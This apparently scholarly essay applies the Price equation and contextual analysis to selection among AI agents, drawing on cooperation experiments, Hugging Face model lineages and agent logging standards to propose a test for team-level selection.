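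In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared selection within one group with selection in a larger population. Their game has six players at a table, each with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. A player's fair share is 2 units a round.

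The researchers tested five models in games, including 1,500 in which two models shared a table. They then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would become most common if agents tended to copy higher earners. They did not run this selection process on a population of agents.

When the whole population formed a single table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its tablemates. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, the models that selection favoured would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

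This can happen when one player misses a single payment. If all six players pay their fair share, each keeps 20 units. If one skips the last payment, the pool ends at 118. That player then holds 22 units and the others 20, but each has only a 10% chance of keeping them, so their expected payoffs are 2.2 and 2.0. Skipping the payment lowers the player's expected payoff by 17.8 units but leaves it 0.2 above the others'. Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92% of cases where the pool entered the last round needing one fair share from every player.

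In a population of 30, with players assigned to tables at random, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always pays exactly its fair share. The switch occurred with only seven or eight agents.

With only one table, the between-group term of the Price equation is zero. In a larger population, players at tables that fail do worse than players at tables that succeed. Making the last payment is then weak altruism, because the player gains overall. Gemini's success therefore doesn't require strong altruism or the copying of whole tables. Huynh and colleagues also caution that a larger population changes more than whom an agent competes with, and that the winners can differ if selection is weak or one of the models is absent.

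The target also makes contextual analysis harder. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Replacing one agent can therefore turn success into failure, though it may do no harm in a group that contributes more than the target requires. A linear regression on the group's average would describe neither case well.

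A June 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues comes closer to breeding hens by the cage. Huynh and colleagues report that its prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but remained prosocial under group selection. The experimenters imposed the group selection, so the result does not show whether agents in use are under group selection.

### Populations without clear groups

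In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated game with their neighbours on a network while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. The study reports a correlation between cooperation and fitness, which is close to the covariance in the Price equation. But neighbours on a network need not form separate groups, which would complicate a division between levels. The neighbour regression used for the deer around the lake would therefore suit this experiment better than a between-group term.

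In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple programs copied the strategies of higher-earning programs, while the LLM agents proposed rules in words and voted for one that all of them would receive. A rule adopted this way is a group trait from the start. It can spread without any agent leaving more copies than another, so counting copies of agents would not detect the change.

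Group size can also alter the agents' behaviour before selection begins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of agents. A trait measured in an agent on its own may therefore poorly predict that agent's trait in a team.

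Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, provides observational data. Its public pages record which account wrote what, when, in which topic community, and how other accounts voted. This is enough to study how phrases and ideas spread, but the pages do not show whose prompt an agent's owner copied, how many copies of an agent were made, or when an owner changed the model behind an account. Votes measure a post's popularity, which may have nothing to do with whether anyone copies the agent. An account can also post in many communities, so a community's members do not necessarily share a fate.

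No published study seems to have applied the multilevel Price equation to data from AI agents, and none of the experiments above reports a contextual analysis. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends the equation in theory to organisations that contain both people and AI, with one term for selection between groups and separate terms for selection among the humans and among the AIs within each group. Its between-group formula counts every group equally, so it would need weights to apply to teams of different sizes.

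Existing experiments could supply some of the data. Pilgrim and colleagues published their prompts, code and transcripts, but their experiment has no groups to compare. Willis and colleagues released the code for their simulations, in which groups affect payoffs. A new run of that code could save each agent's groups, its payoffs and the number of agents that copied it. Because every agent plays in several groups per generation, the analysis would have to avoid counting the same copies more than once.

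## Reading fitness, inheritance and group membership from agent logs

To apply the Price equation and contextual analysis to AI agents, a researcher needs a log with five kinds of information.

| What the log must hold | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A unique, permanent identity for each agent | Linking all the records of one agent |
| Its parent or parents, and what it got from each | Fitness and transmission |
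| Times of creation and removal | Knowing which agents existed on a given date |
| A trait, measured the same way for every agent | Both terms of the Price equation |
| Its teams, with dates | Dividing selection between levels |

Suppose a company runs four agents, J, K, L and M, and the trait is how many times an agent checks its work per task. During one week, the company's software copies some of the agents and alters some of the copies.

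| Agent | Checks per task | Copies made | Mean checks per task among its copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| K | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| L | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| M | 5 | 0 | – |

The agents average 3.5 checks and one copy each. Multiplying each agent's checks by its copies and averaging gives (4 + 3 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2.75, so the covariance is 2.75 − 3.5 = −0.75. J's two copies average 0.5 more checks than J, and L's one copy averages 0.5 more than L, so the transmission term is (2 × 0.5 + 0 + 1 × 0.5)/4 = +0.375. The mean therefore falls by 0.375 to 3.125, which matches the average of the four copies. Selection favoured agents that check less, and changes made during copying offset half of its effect.

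The number of checks should come from a fixed set of test tasks, because an agent given harder work may check more often. The test should also be separate from any that the company uses to choose which agents to copy. Otherwise, an agent with a lucky score is more likely to be copied, and its copies will tend to score lower because they don't share its luck. The covariance is then too large and the transmission term is negative, even if the copying was perfect.

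An agent can also change during its life. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote on the forum Moltbook with their declared interests. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven. Each measurement therefore needs a date. For a trait with no natural scale, such as which tool an agent prefers, one can track the proportion of each type, as Mann does.

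### Copies, survival and share of the work

The deer examples left out the parents once their fawns were counted, but an agent can keep working after a company copies it. Suppose that by the end of the week the company has removed J and K but is still running L and M. There are then several ways to measure fitness, and they don't all give the same direction of selection.

| Measure of fitness | J | K | L | M | Covariance with checks |
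|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies made | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Still running | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Copies, plus itself if still running | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Growth in share of tasks | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.50 |

The third measure describes the whole population of agents, whereas counting only copies describes the newly created agents and counting only survival describes the original four. An agent's fitness between two dates is the number of agents on the later date that descend from it, including itself if it is still there. Selection still favours fewer checks, but the mean number of checks rises slightly, from 3.5 to 3.58. The covariance is −0.25 and the transmission term is again 0.375, and dividing their sum by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives the rise of 0.08.

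The last row compares each agent's share of the company's tasks at the start, 25%, with the share that the agent and its copies had at the end. M kept running, had no copies and ended up with 40% of the work. Selection in this example makes the average agent less careful but the average piece of work more careful. Either result could matter, depending on whether the claim being tested is about which agents exist or how the work gets done. Fitness compares two dates, so a share of tasks on a single date is not a fitness.

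Share of computing power is a riskier measure of fitness. Every check uses computing power, so agents that check more will use more of it even if the company gives all of them the same tasks and copies none of them. The covariance between checking and fitness would then be positive because of how the researcher defined fitness.

A company may also run many instances of the same agent at once, so a headcount can depend on the time of day. For example, it might start a hundred instances of J in the afternoon and shut them down by evening. Instances that pass nothing on before they end are better treated as J's activity than as its offspring, and the share of tasks already measures that activity.

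Agents with different prompts often share one underlying model. If the provider updates that model, all their traits may shift at once without any copying. Each surviving agent then differs from its earlier self, so the shift belongs in the transmission term.

### What a copy inherits

When software copies a prompt word for word and uses the same model, a copy's expected trait is the same as its parent's. When a language model rewrites the prompt, it can change the trait in a consistent direction. Pilgrim and colleagues asked only for rewriting "with variation", and accuracy rose even without selection, but not significantly.

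In a simple model, such a bias could cancel the effect of selection on the mean. Suppose a language model tends to write prompts that lead to eight checks per task, and each rewrite moves an agent a quarter of the way from its parent's number towards eight. If selection lowers the mean by 0.75 in every generation, the population settles at 5.75 checks. Selection takes the mean down to 5, and rewriting closes a quarter of the gap of 3 between that and eight, which brings it back to 5.75. The mean would look stable, although strong selection against checking would be visible in the log in every generation.

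Researchers can measure the bias by having the same model rewrite every agent's prompt many times, whether or not the agent was successful, and testing all the results. This gives the expected change for each parent, whereas J's two copies might differ from J by chance. If the rewriting model is also given each agent's performance, it may use that information to improve the prompts. Such improvements count as transmission, so a rising average alone is not evidence of selection.

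Selection can also happen during copying, for example when the software drafts ten versions of L's prompt, tests them and keeps the best. If the log includes only the chosen draft, the whole improvement will be attributed to transmission, so the log should also include the rejected drafts and their scores.

Some agents keep notes from earlier work and pass them on to their copies. An agent might get its prompt from J, its notes from K and its model from an outside company, so each part needs its own record of ancestry, as Rana and Singh recommend for high-impact agents. Researchers could test which part carries the trait by pairing J's prompt with K's notes, and K's prompt with J's notes, then counting the checks. If several agents write to the same notes, one agent's experience can change the others without any copying.

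Developers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or merge several models into one. A merged model has more than one parent, and Frank's version of the equation can assign each parent a fraction of the credit. Suppose one of J's two copies makes two checks and the other makes three, and the one that makes three is a merger of J and M. Giving each parent half the credit for the merged model, instead of giving J all of it, changes the selection term for copies from −0.75 to −0.375 and the transmission term from +0.375 to zero. The total is the same, but how it is divided between the two terms depends on each parent's share of the credit. The log should therefore record the proportions in which the developer combined the models.

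### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest public record of descent among AI systems is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can add a tag naming the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree began with an IBM model that had 18 direct descendants and 146 in total, over five generations.

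Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, including licences, languages and tasks, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each child differs from its parent by an independent random amount with variance σ², the average squared difference is σ² between parent and child but 2σ² between siblings. If every child also shifts by the same amount μ, the parent–child difference rises to σ² + μ² while the sibling difference stays at 2σ². Siblings are therefore more alike than parent and child when μ² exceeds σ². The shared shift also drives the transmission term.

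Licences, for example, changed in 15% of 320,065 recorded inheritances, generally from more restrictive to more permissive terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits are responsible. These changes would still count as transmission in the Price equation, because they occur between parent and child.

Comparing siblings gives weaker evidence about how models behave, because it uses descriptions that developers or their software wrote. Siblings may also share a tag that names their common parent and that the parent itself lacks, which could explain part of their resemblance.

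Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same collection to track one trait, the ability to work with images as well as text. Vision-language models resulted from 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text models and from 1,005 of 1,526 fine-tunings of vision-language models.

These counts are enough to calculate a transmission term. With z = 1 for a vision-language model, z averages 0.062 among parents, counting each parent once per fine-tuning, and 0.043 among children. Transmission therefore lowered the share of vision-language models by 1.9 percentage points, although some of the apparent losses may only reflect developers choosing a different tag. Vision-language models became more common in the major open model families during 2024 and 2025. Fine-tuning could have contributed to that increase only if developers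 chose vision-language parents often enough to outweigh the losses.

Much of the growth is hard to classify, because about 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent. If these models were new, they would belong in the term for newcomers that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added to the equation. But that term would contain selection and transmission that the researcher could not separate if the models had unrecorded parents. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of all models on the site lacked information about their origins.

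Even a recorded parent may be wrong, because Hugging Face does not verify the tags. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to infer parentage from the models themselves. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the text it trained on, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase. A model with the increases from two training sets is therefore more likely to be a descendant than an ancestor of a model with only one of them.

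The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time in 25 small family trees, where guessing would have succeeded at most 17% of the time. Real collections are likely to be harder, because in this test the method had the original training examples and a complete set of models, and the trees contained no mergers.

The Price equation still balances when a log records the wrong parent. If the company's log recorded M as the parent of L's copy, the selection term for copies would be −0.50 instead of −0.75, and the transmission term would be +0.125 instead of +0.375. The total would still be −0.375, so no one could detect the mistake from the result.

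Missing agents change the total. A snapshot of Hugging Face omits models their owners have already deleted, and a company might similarly erase its records of agents it never copied. Without M, the average number of checks would seem to rise from 3 to 3.125, when it actually fell from 3.5 to 3.125.

### When people choose the parents

People choose which models to fine-tune and often which agents to copy. These choices belong in the selection term, as a farmer's choice of breeding stock does. If a developer copies L because it makes few mistakes and then adds an instruction to check everything twice, the decision to copy L is selection and the added instruction is transmission. The log therefore needs separate entries for the two steps.

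The log should also list the agents that the developer considered and rejected, what the developer knew about each, and the reason for the choice. A developer might copy an agent because it is familiar or was the first of its kind. In Cebrian's data, a single model was the parent in 28% of the fine-tunings that turned one vision-language model into another, but that figure alone does not show whether the model's abilities or its early popularity were responsible.

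To help separate these explanations, the company could pick some of the parents at random from the agents under consideration, so that the developer's preferences could not affect those copies. Comparing them with the copies the developer chose would show how much of the covariance comes from the developer's decisions. A single decision to copy a whole team of five should also appear as one decision, not as five independent pieces of evidence about which agents developers prefer.

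### Agents that work in several teams

Suppose J and K form one team, and L and M another. If we count only copies, the between-group term is −0.50 and the within-group term is −0.25. If J had worked with M, and K with L, both teams would average 3.5 checks, so the between-group term would be zero and the within-group term would be −0.75. An undated list of teams is therefore not enough to calculate these terms if agents change partners during the week.

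Some teams last only a few minutes. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) note in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent may exist only long enough to complete one part of a larger task. A long-lived agent might work in hundreds of these short-lived teams between one count of the agents and the next. Dividing its copies among them would require hundreds of arbitrary fractions.

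The neighbour regression avoids this problem because it needs no team boundaries. For each agent, a researcher averages the traits of all the agents it worked with, weighted by the number of shared tasks, and then regresses fitness on the agent's own trait and this neighbour trait. An agent that did 30 tasks with L (trait 4) and 10 with J (trait 2) would have a neighbour trait of (30 × 4 + 10 × 2)/40 = 3.5. The researcher still has to judge how to weight the tasks, since one long task may matter more than ten short ones.

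The people or software that assemble short-lived teams sometimes reuse a plan, such as one agent that writes code and two that review it. The plan can last for months and be copied, even though each team that follows it disbands within minutes. A claim about selection among plans requires each plan to have its own identity, parent and dates.

Agents can have clear memberships without forming real groups. Feng and colleagues studied a month of activity on Moltbook by 148,335 agents in 5,154 communities and found that 85.6% of the agents took part in only one community, so most could be assigned to a single group. But about two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of interactions between pairs of agents were mutual. If a group consists of individuals that affect one another's fitness, as Sober and Wilson propose, many of these communities may hardly qualify.

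### What logging standards record

Developers and standards bodies are designing agent logs mainly to find faults, control costs and show who authorised what. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has fields for an agent's identity and version, its input and output text, and the tokens it uses. It also distinguishes the model requested from the one that responded, which would help to date a change of model. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no field for a parent agent or for team membership. The closest field to team membership is the workflow name, which can hold the name of a crew of agents.

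OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines records for creating and calling an agent, but not for removing one. Recording the agent's standing instructions is optional because they may contain sensitive information. These definitions were still in development and have since moved to a separate repository, so the fields may change.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a stricter log format, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. Every entry must include the agent's identity and version, the time, the action and its outcome. Another required field, "parent_record_id", refers to the previous entry in the log, not to the agent's parent. A version number can show ancestry while a developer updates one agent in a single line, but not once two different agents descend from the same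 one.

Sharif's format protects privacy by storing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text, instead of the text itself. If the log included a hash of each agent's prompt, a researcher could recognise exact copies, because identical prompts have identical hashes. But changing one word produces a completely different hash, so the researcher couldn't use hashes to tell how similar two prompts are. A company that cannot keep the prompts could still store each agent's test scores and its parent's identity.

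Other proposals track the flow of work. Kühlewind and Birkholz would record which agent delegated a task to which other agent. This shows which agents worked together, but an agent that delegates a task is not necessarily the parent of the agent that receives it. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) connect each agent's prompts and answers to their later effects in *PROV-AGENT*, and demonstrate the system on a project where agents help control a metal 3D printer. Their software records only an identity and a name for the agent itself, although the underlying design allows for more, such as the agent's version and configuration.

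An international standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is also in preparation. It will cover common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached its final draft but was not yet finished.

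None of the three formats described in detail here (OpenTelemetry's, Sharif's, and that of Souza and colleagues) has a dedicated field for an agent's parent. A developer could easily add one, because copying an agent requires specifying which one to copy. This is why Pilgrim and colleagues could trace every lineage in their market. Reconstructing parentage later is much harder, as shown by the error rate Ogawa and colleagues had even under favourable conditions.

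## A test for collective-level selection among AI agents

This test is a proposal. Biologists and economists have used its steps separately, but no published study seems to have run the whole sequence on AI agents.

Suppose a company runs twenty coding agents in two teams of ten, each on its own host server. Some agents, called reporters, post a note to their teammates about every fault they find in the shared code. Team A has eight reporters and team B has two. Every month the company's software makes 140 new agents by copying the existing ones, and the share of reporters has been rising. Someone at the company suspects that selection has begun to act on teams.

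### Stating the claim and the level

That suspicion is too vague to test until we specify the trait, the units, the measure of success and the dates. One testable version is that reporting spread in March because teams with more reporters left more copies per agent, and that they left more copies because of the reporting.

The test has to specify the level first because the Price equation fits several processes in one AI system. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track traits that change during the later stages of a model's training without being targeted. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training as the development of a single model, and counts only whole trained models and their lineages as evolving units. Neither paper is about teams. If the provider retrained the model in March, reporting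 could have spread without selection among agents or teams.

*From Firms to Computation* uses the Price equation for organisations partly because it requires no assumptions about causes. That is an advantage for describing a change, but not for testing the claim above, which makes two causal assertions.

### Four hypotheses about the same agents

Populations 1 to 4 can serve as four explanations of what reporting does. In Population 1, a report saves every teammate from repeating a mistake but takes up the reporter's time. In Population 2, reports help nobody else, and reporters do their own work better. In Population 3, the company makes 70 copies from each team, and reporters get more of them than their teammates do. In Population 4, reporting wastes time, but team A has a faster host.

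The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. In the third row, a non-reporter from team A swaps places with a non-reporter from team B. In the last two rows, non-reporters replace six of team A's reporters while the team stays on its host.

| | 1: Reports help teammates | 2: Reporters work better | 3: Fixed team output | 4: Faster host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, within and between teams | −0.16, +0.36 | +0.64, +0.36 | +0.64, 0 | −0.16, +0.36 |
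| Contextual, individual and group | −0.25, +0.45 | +1.00, 0 | +1.00, −0.36 | −0.25, +0.45 |
| Copies of a non-reporter that moves from A to B | 9 → 6 | 5 → 5 | 3.8 → 6.2 | 9 → 6 |
| Copies of a non-reporter that stays in A as six reporters leave | 9 → 6 | 5 → 5 | 3.8 → 6.2 | 9 → 9 |
| Team A's total copies as six reporters leave | 82 → 58 | 82 → 58 | 70 → 70 | 82 → 88 |

The researcher should calculate both partitions, because the gap between their group terms is the by-product of individual differences. If the contextual group part is zero, this by-product is the whole between-team term. If a negative contextual group part cancels the by-product, each team's output is probably fixed. The company can check this in the rules of its copying software.

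As with the deer, the researcher can distinguish Population 1 from Population 4 only by changing the team on its own host. They need to record individual results as well as the team's total, because the total falls from 82 to 58 in both Populations 1 and 2.

### Shuffled teams and random copying

Before running an experiment, the researcher can check how easily chance would produce the observed figures. She can shuffle the agents between teams, exchanging only agents that do similar work. She can also repeat the month with the same agents, teams and tasks, but have the software pick every parent at random. If reporting still spreads, the prompt rewriting may be introducing it.

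Pilgrim and colleagues ran such a condition with turnover at least as high as the average in their two markets. The turnover rate matters because each replacement can change the population by chance.

If each of the 140 copies is equally likely to come from any of the original twenty agents, chance alone gives a between-team term of 0.36 or more in about 2.6% of months. If the software can also copy the new agents during the month, chance differences early in the month tend to grow, and the figure rises to about 25%. Similarly, in Pilgrim and colleagues' runs without selection, an average of 32% of the final agents descended from the most successful of the twenty founders.

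Shuffling the original twenty agents accounts for this compounding because each keeps its own number of descendants, while a test that treats the 140 new agents as separate observations does not account for it.

### Randomising teams and hosts

*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) analyses experiments that randomise in two stages, a design that would suit the agents well. The researcher first draws each team's share of reporters at random, then draws which of its members will report. If reporting depends on one line of an agent's prompt, the researcher can add or delete that line. Finally, the researcher assigns hosts, budgets and tasks to the teams at random, so that host speed is no longer correlated with the kind of team. If the company normally gives better hosts to teams of reporters as a reward, a second version of the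 experiment should keep that rule, because the hosts are then part of how reporting helps.

Editing the prompt is better than moving existing reporters between teams. *Peers as treatments* (Krauth 2025) does not assume that peers affect one another through the trait a researcher has measured. Even with random teams, a positive b2 might mean only that reporters make good teammates, perhaps because their prompts also tell them to write clearer code.

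When editing is impossible, the researcher can still control the make-up of the teams. In *Randomization Inference for Peer Effects*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2018) studied students in four-person dormitory rooms at a Chinese university. They note that purely random assignment may produce too few rooms of the kinds a researcher wants to compare, and propose fixing the number of rooms of each kind in advance. Here, a random division of the twenty agents would seldom give a split as uneven as eight reporters in one team and two in the other.

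Uneven teams create a different problem, because reporters then mostly work with other reporters. Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, argues that the strongest evidence comes from varying people's peers independently of their own characteristics. The researcher could do this by tossing a coin to decide whether one chosen agent in each team reports, and deciding separately which of its nine teammates report. Angrist adds that such designs have found few socially significant effects among people, which is a reason not to assume that b2 will be large among agents.

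Random assignment also protects against a false team effect caused by errors in measuring the trait. Suppose Population 2 is correct, so b1 is 4 and b2 is zero, but the test for reporting misclassifies one agent in ten. With teams like A and B, the regression would give a b1 of about 2.7 and a b2 of about 2.3, and adding more teams of the same kind would not correct these estimates. The team average helps predict which agents the test has misclassified, so it picks up part of the individual effect. With random teams, b2 would average zero. *Misclassification in Linear-in-Means Models*, by Balestra, Eugster and Puljic, reports that with many random groups, the main remaining error is that a real peer effect is underestimated.

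*Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes a test for randomly assigned teams that does not assume a linear relation. If teammates make no difference, each agent would have had the same result in any team. The researcher can therefore redraw the teams thousands of times by the original procedure, keep every agent's result fixed, and count how often the redrawn teams produce an effect at least as large as the one observed in the actual teams.

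Testing a narrower question can require limits on which agents exchange conditions. Suppose seven agents, three of them reporters, work in one team of three and two pairs, and the question is whether having one reporter as a teammate has a different effect from having none. If the researcher exchanges these two conditions freely between agents, each of the three reporters could end up with exactly one reporter as a teammate. No set of teams could produce that, because three reporters cannot be divided into pairs. Basse and colleagues show that, in the designs they consider, the researcher must exchange conditions only between two reporters or between two non-reporters.

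Li and colleagues also assume that the make-up of one room does not affect students in another, which a single experiment cannot test. Teams of agents could easily break this assumption. Willis and colleagues describe assistants that share an online service, where heavy use by some slows it down for all. Fixing the total at 140 copies has a similar effect, because team A can gain a copy only if team B loses one. The company could give each team its own computing quota and measure success by completed tasks, or run many separate populations and compare them.

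The last step combines the slopes from the experiment with the variances in the ordinary logs to predict w̄Δz̄, then compares the prediction with the observed value. In Population 1, both are +0.20. In Population 4, the prediction is −0.25, which differs from the observed value by 0.45 because of how the company had allocated its hosts.

### How many teams the test needs

Agents in a team share a host, a budget and any bad luck with the team's tasks. Adding agents to a team averages out individual luck but not these shared factors. The number of teams therefore largely determines how precisely a researcher can estimate b2.

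For example, suppose half the teams have 80% reporters and half have 20%. The company assigns hosts at random, and a fast host adds three copies per agent, as in Population 4. Individual luck has a standard deviation of two copies. The table compares the standard error of b2 calculated from these assumptions with the standard error from a regression that treats every agent as independent.

| Teams | Agents per team | Agents in all | True standard error of b2 | Reported if agents count as independent |
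|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.79 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 160 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 1.59 | 0.26 |

Quadrupling the number of teams halves the error, but putting sixteen times as many agents into the same ten teams reduces it by only about a tenth. The regression output would wrongly show a large improvement in the second case.

A researcher could detect a contextual effect of 5, as in Population 1, with little more than ten teams. For an effect of 1, the researcher would need about 250 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If the researcher put equal numbers of each kind of team on fast and slow hosts and included the host in the regression, about 55 teams would be enough.

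Even separate teams are not independent if their agents have a recent common ancestor. Copies of one prompt share its strengths and mistakes, so a hundred of them may succeed for a single reason. If the results of twenty agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of two unrelated agents. The ancestor's other traits spread along with reporting, and the regression cannot separate their effects from the effect of reporting.

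Pilgrim and colleagues therefore based their significance tests on ten runs per condition, not on their 1,751 prompts. Huynh and colleagues likewise counted games instead of players, because the players in a game share its history and outcome. The company's safest design is to start many separate populations from different founding prompts and add the reporting instruction to a random half of the founders in each.

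### Three findings that need different evidence

A researcher who completes these steps could reach any of three conclusions, and it would be easy to mistake one for another.

| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Team composition affects agents' success | An agent leaves more or fewer copies when its teammates change and its host does not | No change, in a study with enough teams to detect one |
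| Selection favours a team trait | Teams with the trait leave more copies because of what it does for their members | A by-product, a fixed team output or a better host explains the difference |
| Teams reproduce with inherited differences | New teams resemble the particular team they came from | New teams resemble other parent teams just as closely |

Populations 1 and 3 both show an effect of team composition. Only Population 1 shows selection for a team trait in the sense used here, because in Population 3 team A leaves 70 copies whatever its members do. Goodnight would count Population 3 as well, so the researcher should say beforehand whether cases with fixed team output count as selection for a team trait.

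The experiment by Willis and colleagues could be adapted to test for selection of a team trait. They suggested that groups made up only of Collective agents kept that attitude common when groups had four members. Their code could instead spread Collective agents as evenly as possible across groups. If the Collective share in the public goods game then stayed near 40%, their explanation would be wrong. They ran each version 100 times, which gave a standard error of about one percentage point, so even a modest fall would be visible.

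A negative result should rule out an effect large enough to matter. In Population 1, where reporting reduces an agent's copies by one and 36% of the variance lies between teams, reporting spreads only if b2 is above 2.8. An estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 would count strongly against the claim that benefits to teammates outweigh that loss. The same estimate with a standard error of 2 would be inconclusive.

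An effect of composition or selection for a team trait does not make a team a new kind of individual. For that, Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, again requires whole units to reproduce and pass on their differences. An AI system that its developers keep retraining may last for years and change how people live without meeting this requirement. Businesses compete and differ from one another, but they do not ordinarily reproduce either. Rainey suggests that this could change if AI systems held a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods and could be copied to a new site, where they would recruit people and build a similar firm.

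To claim that the coding agents have formed a new collective individual, a researcher needs evidence that teams reproduce with inherited differences, and that those differences affect how many new teams each team founds. Suppose two teams differ by 24 copies a month, and the teams copied from them differ by 18 on randomly assigned hosts. The new teams have inherited three quarters of the difference. The researcher could then mix the copied agents at random into other teams. If the difference disappeared, it depended on which agents worked together. If it reappeared whenever new agents followed the old team's plan, it was inherited through the plan.

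The claim fails if new teams do not resemble their parents, or if the traits they share with their parents do not affect how many teams they found. It also fails if the company assembles every team from a common pool of agents and never copies a team or its plan. No statistics are needed in that case, because no team has a parent.
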